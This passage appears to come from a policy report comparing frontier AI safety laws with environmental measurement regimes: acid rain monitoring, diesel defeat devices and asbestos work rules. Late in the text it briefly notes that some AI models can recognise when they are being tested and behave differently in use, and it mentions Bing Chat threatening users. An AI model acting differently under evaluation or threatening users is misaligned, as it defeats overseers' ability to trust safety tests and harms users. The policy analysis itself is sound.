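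Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two laws. The law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance, so an auditor could presumably find that a firm had followed its framework even if the framework's thresholds were far too high.

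The penalties are small for firms of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as "large", a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

### The European rule

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models and could cause serious, widespread harm. This standard rises as the best models improve, so the Act also presumes that a model qualifies once its training uses more than a set amount of computation.

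The Act leaves much of the detail to a code that providers can choose to sign. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider has to work through a fixed sequence before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
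2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model and scenarios of how harm might occur, and estimates probability and severity.
3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has set in its own framework.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, and proceeds only if they are.

In the last step, a provider that finds a risk unacceptable must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The provider itself decides whether the risk is unacceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose the level of risk they accept, and considers it critical that they define that level in advance so that they cannot adjust it to suit a particular release. This limits providers' discretion, but not completely, because a provider may update its framework if it records how and why and gives the EU's AI Office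 the new version within five business days of confirming it.

The provider must define the tiers by what the model can do, and the tiers must be "measurable". The estimate of risk can be much looser. Under the Code, it can be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact. A provider might therefore measure a model's score on a biology test quite precisely and then describe the resulting danger to the public in one word.

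The Code also requires a safety margin, partly because testers may not have tried hard enough, with good tools, prompts or further training, to bring out everything the model can do (weak elicitation). The provider sets the size of the margin, and the Code gives no figure or formula.

The Code's most mechanical test is for models that resemble an older, safer one. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than the old one on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, and if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. An outsider with access to both models could check the scores. The test works only for models that add little or no dangerous capability, so it cannot settle the hard cases.

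The AI Office automatically gets more evidence for challenging a provider than a state attorney general does. The provider must send it a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report must include all the relevant test results, a description of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can ask for more samples. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a provider has complied with the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

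| Rule | Trigger | What someone must measure | Who measures | Who can dispute the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Capability tiers, and whether the risk is acceptable | The provider, in some cases with outside evaluators | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Training computation, plus revenue for most duties | Whether the model has reached the developer's own thresholds | The developer | The Attorney General, in a civil suit | $1 million per violation |
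| New York RAISE Act, final text | Same as California | Same as California | The developer | The Attorney General, in a civil suit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California and New York | Closely follows California and New York | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | The Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE bill, 2025 print | Training computation and its cost | Whether release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | The Attorney General, who could also seek an injunction | $10 million, then $30 million |

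### Words that call for a judgement

The Code describes the chemical and biological risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A tester has to decide what to compare the AI model with, such as a search engine or last year's model. The tester also has to decide what to measure, such as the hours a novice saves, the number of steps the novice completes or the chance that the weapon works. Two competent testers could run the same experiment, agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the barriers had fallen significantly.

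California's wording raises similar questions. "Expert-level assistance" depends on which expert the tester has in mind, since a newly qualified microbiologist and the head of a weapons programme know very different things. The law also excludes risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", so a tester who gets a correct answer from a model must also work out whether a determined person could have found something similar in public sources. The main definition of catastrophic risk uses "material" or "materially" twice without giving a numerical threshold.

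The Code is precise in places. Its definition of outside attackers who might steal a model covers groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A security team can plan against an attacker described this way, but someone still has to find out whether the defences would hold.

The laws let firms set the thresholds, so firms could supply the missing numbers. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), its comparison of company policies with the Code. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, found that such frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. A state that holds a firm to its own framework will therefore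 often have to interpret the framework's wording as well as the law's.

California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law covers, and to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". That instruction applies to the figures for computation and revenue, which were already fairly easy to verify. The law has no similar instruction for the capability thresholds in a company's framework.

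### Two thresholds against the zoning checklist

DMJM's four conditions for a measured zoning limit also provide a rough check on the text of the AI rules, but not on how well tests of a model work in practice.

For a capability threshold, take California's phrase about expert-level help with a weapon, and suppose that a developer copies it into its framework unchanged.

- **Accepted level:** partly met. "Expert-level" points to a standard, but the law does not identify the expert or the tasks.
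- **Instrument:** unmet. The law does not name a test or a way to score one.
- **Steady readings:** unmet. A model's abilities can change with further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. The law requires a new report for a substantially modified version, but it lets the developer define "substantially".
- **Affordable for the regulator:** unmet. The law does not give any state office the task of testing models, or money to do it. New York does better on money, since it charges large developers for the cost of administering its act, but it does not require its office to test models either.

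One risk threshold is the Code's rule that a provider may proceed only if the risk of a chemical or biological attack is acceptable.

- **Accepted level:** unmet in the Code, because each provider sets its own. Two providers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the Code.
- **Instrument:** unmet. The provider must use state-of-the-art methods of estimating risk, but no instrument reads the chance of an attack, and the Code accepts an estimate in words.
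- **Steady readings:** unmet. The risk depends on who uses the model and whether they get round its safeguards, as well as on the model. The Code deals with this sensibly by requiring monitoring after release and an updated report when circumstances change.
- **Affordable for the regulator:** partly met. The provider pays for the assessment and the AI Office receives the results, but the Code does not provide staff or money for the Office to repeat the work.

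Judging by these texts, a regulator could check a capability threshold more easily than a risk threshold. A developer or a state could define "expert-level" much more precisely by naming a set of tasks and a passing score. It is harder to see how anyone could do the same for an acceptable risk of a biological attack, which also depends on how unidentified people behave.

### Why these are not permit systems

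Most of these laws do not require a developer to get permission. A Chicago court required the owner of a proposed scrap yard to show, before receiving a permit, that the yard would meet the city's limits. California, New York and Illinois do not require AI developers to give officials any such proof before release. The EU's Code calls for a detailed justification, but the AI Office does not have to approve it. If the Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the provider sends an interim report without delay.

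New York's filing requirement works like a business registration, although it looks more like a permit. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, which an official can check without knowing anything about the model.

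When a town could not measure a proposed factory's noise or smell, the uncertainty gave its zoning board more power, because the applicant had to convince the board. Under the present AI laws, uncertainty about a model's capabilities leaves more power with the developer, which can release a model it believes is below the threshold, even if it has talked itself into that belief. Arbitrary refusals by officials, a serious worry in zoning, are therefore not much of a danger under these laws.

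Zoning is a closer parallel when it comes to enforcement after a factory opened. The town then had to prove a violation and often lacked the means. A state attorney general who thinks a developer has misjudged its model is in a similar position, and may know less about the model than a building inspector knew about a noisy factory, since the inspector could at least hear the noise from outside. Procedural failures are much easier to prove, because a missing report or a late incident notice breaks the law regardless of what the model can do.

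### Enforcement to date

Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. SB 53 has applied only since January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Both will publish only anonymised, combined information, so readers may be able to tell how many incidents occurred, but not which developer's thresholds failed to give warning.

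Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national model, and its account omits the incident reports and risk summaries that developers must send to the state. Those documents give officials some information, but developers write them, and the law gives officials no power to rerun a test whose result they doubt. The best evidence that a threshold was wrongly judged may come from an employee who worked on the assessment. SB 53 protects such employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the firm has broken the law and report it to the Attorney General.

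## The first view: keep the outcome rule and build the measurement

A regulator that cannot tell whether a firm has met a standard can keep the standard and improve the measurement. The best precedent is the US acid rain programme, under which power plants have monitored their own chimney gases continuously since 1995. The main evidence against this approach comes from diesel engines that passed the official emissions test but polluted far more on the road.

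### The case for measuring the outcome

Supporters of this view start from what the public wants. People living downwind of a power station care about what they breathe, not which filter the owner installed. A regulator who checks only that the filter is installed may never learn that it has stopped working or that the plant has switched to dirtier coal.

Rules about anything other than the result can also go out of date. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that rules like this are based on the assumption that models become more capable through bigger training runs. By then, developers were also improving their models by having them do more computation while answering a question, which may not count as training. A rule about what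 a model can do would apply however the developer produced the ability.

Finally, a legal standard creates demand for instruments, because few firms will pay to measure something that no law limits. On this view, the American towns that in the 1950s passed zoning limits they could not measure should have paid for research, as Chicago did.

### Monitors in the smokestack

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a major cause of acid rain. The resulting Acid Rain Program gave plants allowances, each permitting them to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. According to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), the number a plant received depended on its past fuel consumption and a specified emission rate. Plants can trade allowances, but each must hold enough to cover its emissions for the year.

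Trading would not work without accurate measurement. Suppose a plant with 10,000 allowances emits 10,000 tons but reports only 8,000. It can sell the 2,000 allowances it appears not to need, and the buyer can emit another 2,000 tons. Both plants look compliant, but total emissions are 2,000 tons higher than the programme allows. The law therefore required plants to measure and record their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously.

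EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1998), an official notice about the monitoring rules, says that utilities had to install continuous monitors for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide. EPA issued the detailed rules in January 1993, and plants began collecting data for the programme two years later. One instrument measures the concentration of a gas in the chimney, another measures how fast the gas is flowing, and the two readings together give the amount emitted.

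The plants run these monitors themselves, so EPA needed a way to check them. Under the federal rule *Initial certification and recertification procedures* (eCFR), each monitor must pass a set of tests before a plant can use it in the programme. Testers then periodically audit its accuracy by comparing its readings with a separate measurement of the same gas. EPA's *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997) reported that monitors passed 98.1 per cent of these audits between January 1995 and June 1996, and that in 94.5 per cent of all audits they did well enough to qualify for less frequent ones. EPA's *Alternate Performance Specifications for Relative Accuracy Test Audits* (2022) found that the average differences between the two measurements of sulphur dioxide stayed stable from 2017 through 2021.

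Monitors sometimes break, and a plant's owner might be tempted to leave one broken while the plant was polluting heavily. Under the rules described in EPA (2021), the plant fills short, rare gaps in the data with the average of the valid hours before and after. As gaps become longer or more frequent, the required formulas become more likely to overstate emissions. Eventually the plant may have to report the highest concentration or flow it could produce, even if it was running well below full power. A plant must also report maximum values when a monitor loses its certification, according to a copy of the rule published by J. J. Keller, a compliance company. Every overstated ton uses up an allowance that the plant could have sold, so the owner has a good reason to repair the monitor quickly.

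Missing data have been rare. In the second quarter of 1996, plants substituted values in less than 3 per cent of 5.32 million hourly records. From 2015 to 2019, the share was 0.6 per cent across 3,963 generating units, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same instruments. In the later period, about 42 per cent of the substituted hours used the formulas most likely to overstate emissions, so plants did incur the penalty for long gaps.

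EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023) reports that every facility in the Acid Rain Program held enough allowances for 2022. A facility that falls short must surrender extra allowances. EPA's *2022 Progress Report At A Glance* (2023) puts power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions that year at 852,000 tons, 93 per cent below 1995. Other federal rules covered many of the same plants by then, so the programme does not account for all of the reduction.

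The perfect compliance record shows only that plants held enough allowances for the emissions they reported. The record is convincing because audits support the reports and EPA publishes the hourly data, so outsiders can check it for irregularities. EPA (2023) calls this openness "a cornerstone" of the success of its power plant programmes, though the agency is assessing its own work.

The programme met all four conditions that the consulting firm DMJM set out for a measured limit in its 1972 zoning study. The number of allowances fixed the acceptable total, instruments could detect the gas, continuous recording dealt with variation, and the plants paid for the monitors. But smokestack monitors existed before 1990. The law required plants to install and maintain them, which is much easier than creating a new measurement science.

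### Engines that passed the test

Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, compare two scandals in which diesel manufacturers met an emissions test and defeated its purpose.

In the 1990s, heavy-duty truck engines had to pass a 20-minute laboratory test. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, an earlier article by Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, says the test averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force). According to EPA, the manufacturers programmed their engines to run cleanly under those conditions. After a truck had been on the open road for some time, the engine's computer changed the fuel settings to improve fuel economy and responsiveness. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain, then rose to as much as three times the limit.

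EPA discovered the problem in 1997 when it tested one company's engine. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) names seven manufacturers, which together had 95 per cent of the American market and had sold an estimated 1.3 million of the engines. In 1998 alone, these engines emitted more than 1.3 million tons of excess nitrogen oxides, about as much as 65 million cars would emit. Coglianese and Nash report that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. The companies agreed to spend over $1 billion, including $83.4 million in civil penalties. Most of the rest was for introducing cleaner engines, rebuilding older ones, recalling pickup trucks and running new tests.

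The manufacturers denied having installed illegal "defeat devices", and some commentators took their side. An article from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the engines met EPA's standards on EPA's own test, using electronic controls that EPA had approved. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms*, a reply to a book making a similar argument, defends the case as ordinary enforcement rather than rulemaking through litigation. The Clean Air Act banned defeat devices separately from the emissions limit, so passing the test was never a manufacturer's only duty. Still, the critics identified a real weakness in the limit. If the government defines it by a 20-minute test, a manufacturer can reasonably ask what limit applies after three hours on a motorway.

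Volkswagen's case was simpler. Its diesel cars' computers apparently detected a connection to laboratory equipment and ran the engine cleanly only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit. The deception lasted nearly seven years and led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

A test can also miss the purpose of a rule even when nobody cheats. Coglianese's article describes how American safety tests for air bags used dummies the size of an average adult man. Manufacturers designed air bags that worked for people that size, but the bags inflated with enough force to kill children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

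Coglianese and Nash argue in *The Law of the Test* (2017), their longer study of the diesel cases, that the main attraction of a performance standard, the freedom to choose a method, also lets firms find methods that pass the test but frustrate the policy. They want regulators to think in advance about how firms might respond to a test and to keep looking for signs of evasion afterwards, rather than abandon performance standards.

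Power plants had less opportunity to do this. Their monitors record every hour of ordinary operation, so a plant could not run cleanly for a 20-minute test and then change its settings unobserved. Vehicle regulators, by contrast, tested vehicles only briefly, under conditions that manufacturers knew in advance.

### Taking the instruments onto the road

Supporters of measurement can respond to the diesel cases by calling for road tests, using portable instruments that sample a vehicle's exhaust as it travels. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to do this, and their tests of two Volkswagens led to the exposure of the company's fraud. Regulators were embarrassed that an outside group had to pay for the better measurement.

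Road testing has since become part of regulation. The 1998 settlement required truck engine manufacturers to pass additional tests designed to reveal new defeat devices. Since 2017 the EU has required new types of car to be road-tested with portable instruments.

These tests are harder to turn into a firm limit, because hills, weather, traffic and driving style all affect emissions. Regulators therefore allow some extra emissions on the road. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* criticised an EPA proposal that would have multiplied the laboratory limit by 1.5, with a further margin for measurement accuracy. An engine with a laboratory limit of 100 units could then have emitted 150 on the road, plus the margin. The group campaigns for stricter limits, but its arithmetic is right. With large enough allowances, a strict laboratory limit can still permit high emissions on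 the road.

Road tests haven't ended the problem either. Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, later settled new accusations that it had used defeat devices. Courthouse News reported that the company agreed to recall more than 600,000 Ram pickup trucks and pay a record civil fine under the Clean Air Act.

### A common threshold for AI models

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose something close to this approach for AI. Developers would share a minimum threshold, or "floor", for each type of risk, and a procedure for measuring whether a model had crossed it. Any developer could still set a stricter threshold for itself.

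Their most developed proposal concerns cyberattacks. Testers give a model access to a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model crosses the lowest floor if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The testers must fix in advance the number of attempts, the software that connects the model to the network, and a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

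No model had completed the attack before 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, completed 16 steps on average but did not finish the attack in any of ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold, so the company classified GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework no longer had one, so its model's stronger result triggered no requirements there. A common floor would have required extra safeguards for both models.

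The proposed rule has a statistical flaw. To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the model's success rate and require its lower end to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so one lucky attempt is still enough. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 40 per cent chance of meeting the requirement in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty, so whoever chooses the number of attempts is in effect setting part of the threshold.

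The fixed budget shares a drawback with the truck engine test. It allows fair comparisons between models, but a well-funded attacker can use more than 100 million tokens. Models did up to 59 per cent better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and their performance showed no sign of levelling off.

Anterola and colleagues also try to estimate the harm such a model could cause. They multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, then subtract the damage that would have happened without AI. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview with open public access, they get about $68 billion of additional damage a year. They present this as an illustration because they chose many of the inputs themselves and because their starting figure for global cybercrime is uncertain. They use $500 billion a year, but it could plausibly be anywhere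 from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They left out any benefit from defenders using AI. The floor doesn't depend on the estimate. A regulator could repeat the network test and expect a similar count, but could not check the $68 billion in the same way.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible floor. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and find that most tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge. Few cover the practical work of preparing and spreading an agent. Anthropic has come closest to testing the whole process, in trials that compared people working with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 raised scores for written laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a threshold of 2 that the company had set beforehand. Anthropic judged the next model slightly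 less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be noise, and outsiders can't repeat them.

A better test would not solve the whole problem. Investigators can compare estimates of cyber risk with records of real break-ins. Experts can also estimate the chance of success at each stage of a biological attack, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times to check those estimates against.

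The third floor is for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times as fast as the existing trend for at least three months. Researchers could in principle measure this if they agreed on how to track progress, but by the time anyone could confirm the crossing, the field would have made about fifteen months' normal progress.

### Who can run the tests

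The UK AI Security Institute has used the simulated network to test successive models. It also evaluated Mythos Preview independently and reported that the model solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. A government laboratory can therefore already measure some dangerous capabilities, whereas the zoning offices of the 1950s had no way to measure an odour. However, Anterola and colleagues note that independent researchers have not yet replicated the network test.

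The institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell observed in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the British approach to AI had until then lacked any basis in statute. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was in a similar position. Caputo wrote in January 2025 that it had mostly evaluated models in partnership with the companies that made them. The Acid Rain Program requires the owners of covered plants to install monitors, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline a voluntary test or share the model too late for a thorough one.

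The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers, but Caputo questioned how it would divide its "scarce resources" among the many models that might need attention. Authority to inspect a model is of limited use without people who know how to test it.

An auditor also has to check more than the model itself. Suppose a developer says its model is safe to release because only approved customers can use its hacking abilities. To check this, an auditor would need to know how often people get past the identity checks, evade the monitoring, break into approved accounts or trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber floor as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no authority can demand this information and punish a developer for missing a common floor.

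### Regulating in order to get evidence

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that governments should wait for better evidence. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument in 2024 when he vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047, saying the state's approach should rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing.

Much of the evidence belongs to companies that have reasons to keep it private. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions that caused it. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice will have little evidence of risk to show a government, even if the risk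 is large.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since requiring developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents produces the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU already had nine, and California has since adopted several.

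The argument is persuasive for rules that require information, but it only partly supports an outcome rule. A ban on releasing models above a given level of risk is a substantive rule, and by this argument weak evidence may justify delaying it. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of some process rules, such as registration, practically negligible next to the risks of AI, but they don't measure it. Their claim is plausible for registration, but less so for an independent assessment of every advanced model.

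Evidence also differs from measurement. The acid rain law required measurements of a particular quantity in a standard unit, so EPA could add up the results and compare plants. California's law requires each developer to summarise its own assessments in its own terms. Officials may learn a lot from these summaries, but they can't easily tell from them which of two developers has the more dangerous model.

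### What AI could borrow from the smokestack

The table compares the main features of the acid rain programme with current practice in AI.

| Feature | Power plants | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the instrument measures | The regulated gas itself | Performance on tasks that stand in for possible harm |
| Common unit | Tons of sulphur dioxide | Completed attacks on a shared network, for cyber risk; none for biological risk |
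| Timing | Every hour of operation | Mostly tests before release, with some monitoring afterwards |
| Checks on the instrument | Certification and regular accuracy audits | Some government testing; no required certification of tests |
| Missing results | The plant must report values likely to overstate emissions | No general legal penalty; some developers assume the worst voluntarily |
| Publication | Hourly data for each plant | Summaries written by the developer |

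AI testing most resembles the vehicle laboratory in its timing. A developer or government institute tests a model for a limited period, and users then do whatever they like with it. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, so they could behave differently in tests than in use even if nobody at the developer intended it. The nearest equivalent to a smokestack monitor would be a record of how people use the model after release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep such a record, subject to its users' privacy. If it publishes the model's files for anyone to download, it can't see what most people do with them.

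Even a complete record of how people use a model would not measure the harm. A monitor in a chimney can measure sulphur dioxide as the gas leaves, but a criminal may combine a model's answers with other tools and attack a company months later, and the victim might never learn that AI was involved.

The treatment of missing data would be easier to copy. In 2025 OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" threshold for biological risk, but it applied that classification as a precaution. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 and the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A law could make this compulsory by treating a model as over the threshold until its developer had produced a valid result showing that it was below. This would give developers a reason to pay for good tests, just as the missing-data rule gives plant owners a reason to repair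 their monitors. The burden would be greatest for biological risk, where every advanced model would need the extra safeguards until someone devised a test that could show it was below the threshold.

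## The second view: prescribe the means

When nobody can measure a harm, a regulator can require a step that reduces it and check that the firm took the step. American law does this for asbestos. Before demolishing a large building, wrecking crews must wet the insulation, because nobody could find a practical way to measure the dust that escapes. The rule comes from section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers the most dangerous air pollutants. For two decades, that section required EPA to set limits that were safe for public health, and the agency set them for only seven pollutants.

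### What an inspector can see

Dust from a demolition drifts away in the open air, with no chimney where a monitor could be installed. The cancers that asbestos causes may appear 20 or 30 years later, when it is very hard to trace them to one building. But the inspector and the foreman can both see whether the insulation is wet, and the foreman knows before work starts exactly what the law requires.

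A rule like this requires officials to know much less. They have to know that water keeps asbestos dust down, but not how much dust leaves a particular site or how many people it will harm. The rule also leaves less to argue about when a firm applies for permission. In 1955 the builder of a soap factory had to persuade a New Jersey zoning board that the factory would be quiet enough. If the township had required a particular silencer instead, the builder could have shown the board a drawing of it.

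### Seven pollutants in twenty years

Under the 1970 version of section 112, EPA had to list air pollutants that could cause death or serious illness. It had to propose a limit within 180 days of listing a pollutant and make the limit final within another 180 days. Each limit had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Congress did not explicitly allow EPA to consider cost, and according to a summary that Senator Edmund Muskie gave the Senate, some plants might have to close.

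Carcinogens made this very hard to apply. EPA thought there might be no completely safe concentration of a carcinogen in the air. If so, only a limit of zero would provide an ample margin of safety, and a zero limit on vinyl chloride, the raw material for a common plastic, could have shut down the industry. In 1976 EPA instead told vinyl chloride plants to reduce emissions as far as the best available technology allowed. An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing zero emissions as a goal but never adopted the proposal.

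The record up to 1984 comes from Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, a 1985 article by a policy scholar at Harvard.

| Period | Pollutants EPA listed | Final limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon and Ford | Asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride | All four |
| Carter | Benzene, radionuclides, arsenic | None |
| Reagan, 1981 to early 1983 | None | None |
| Reagan, 1983–84 | Coke oven emissions | Some sources of benzene |

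EPA had set limits for only seven substances by the time Congress rewrote the section in 1990, according to Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992). Much of this required lawsuits. For example, EPA issued its final limits for asbestos, beryllium and mercury only after the Environmental Defense Fund obtained a court order.

Environmental groups complained that dozens of pollutants were unregulated, while industry worried that the law might force EPA to regulate trivial risks at any cost. Graham blamed the delay on the design of the law. Listing a pollutant committed EPA to a very strict limit on a short deadline, so officials kept studying the evidence and put off the listing. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, published in 1986, gave a similar explanation. It also described a bargain that environmentalists were offering. They would accept limits based on the best available technology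 if EPA listed many more pollutants.

Risk assessment could not settle the argument. Estimates of the cancers associated with the 37 priority pollutants EPA was studying ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year. Estimates of the share of lung cancer caused by air pollution ranged from almost none to 20 per cent. Much of the evidence came from animals, or from workers who had breathed far higher concentrations than the public did. EPA proposed limits for radionuclides under a court order and then withdrew them, and an official called the risk "rather trivial".

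A shortage of instruments was therefore only part of the problem. Officials mostly lacked an acceptable level, the first of the four conditions that the consultants DMJM set for a workable zoning limit. Politics also mattered, since the same law produced four final limits under Nixon and Ford and none in the first two years under Reagan.

### Limits copied from the best plants

In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and groups of pollutants in the Act itself instead of waiting for EPA to decide what was hazardous. It also changed how EPA sets the first limit. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, EPA divides polluters into categories and bases each category's limit on what its cleanest plants already achieve. In a category of at least 30 existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per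 cent. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

Suppose a category has 50 plants, and the best six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a pollutant for every ton of product. Their average is 4 grams, so every existing plant must emit no more than 4 grams per ton. EPA can set this limit without knowing how many cancers 4 grams would cause. It may set a stricter limit if it considers the extra reduction achievable, but it must then consider cost.

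Most of these rules are still performance standards in form, because a plant may use any method that gets it to 4 grams, and someone still has to measure the emissions. But the source of the number changed. Congress had made a similar change for water pollution in 1972, from goals for river quality to limits on discharges.

Congress kept the health standard but moved it to a second stage. Eight years after setting a technology-based limit, EPA must decide whether the remaining risk calls for a stricter one. For a carcinogen, it must act if the most exposed person still has an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more.

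The Act also gave EPA ten years to cover every category on its initial list. If EPA missed the deadline for a category by 18 months, large plants in that category had to apply for permits, and officials would work out an equivalent limit for each plant. This case-by-case permitting is slower than applying a general rule but better than having no limit.

Wichers and colleagues, who were lawyers in private practice, thought the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one. EPA, however, expected the new standards, once fully in force, to cut toxic emissions by nearly 1.5 million tons a year, almost 15 times the reduction it had achieved in the 20 years before 1990. That was the agency's forecast for its own programme, and tons of pollution are only a proxy for illness. But even a programme that fell far short of this forecast would have cut more tons than the old one.

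### The wrecking company that didn't use water

A regulator cannot base emission limits on the best plants when nobody can measure what any plant emits. For asbestos, EPA first proposed in 1971 to ban all visible dust from demolishing or repairing any building except a single-family house. Commenters replied that crews often could not do the work without making visible dust. In 1973 EPA dropped the ban and instead required crews to wet crumbly asbestos insulation, remove it before knocking down load-bearing parts of the building, and keep the debris wet.

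Prosecutors charged Adamo Wrecking with breaking this rule at a building in Detroit. EPA had told the company about the rule, and the company had promised in writing to follow it on future jobs, including this one. The company argued that the Act made it a crime to violate an "emission standard", and that an instruction to use water was not one.

In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed with the company. They reasoned that Congress had told EPA to set each standard at a "level", which implied a quantity. A violation could also bring a year in prison and a fine of $25,000 a day, and the majority would not let EPA turn a work rule into an emission standard simply by calling it one. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that nobody could measure asbestos emissions, so if Congress had required EPA to regulate them using only numerical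 limits, it had "commanded an impossible task".

By then, Congress had given EPA explicit power to write work rules, but the 1977 change came too late to save the case against Adamo. EPA had asked for this power soon after several wrecking companies in Illinois began defeating similar charges in late 1974. It later used the power to reinstate the asbestos rules.

### When to give up the number

The power is now section 112(h). It works as a procedure for deciding when an outcome standard should give way to a prescriptive one:

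1. **Start with a numerical limit.** EPA may use something else only if it is "not feasible to prescribe or enforce" an emission standard.
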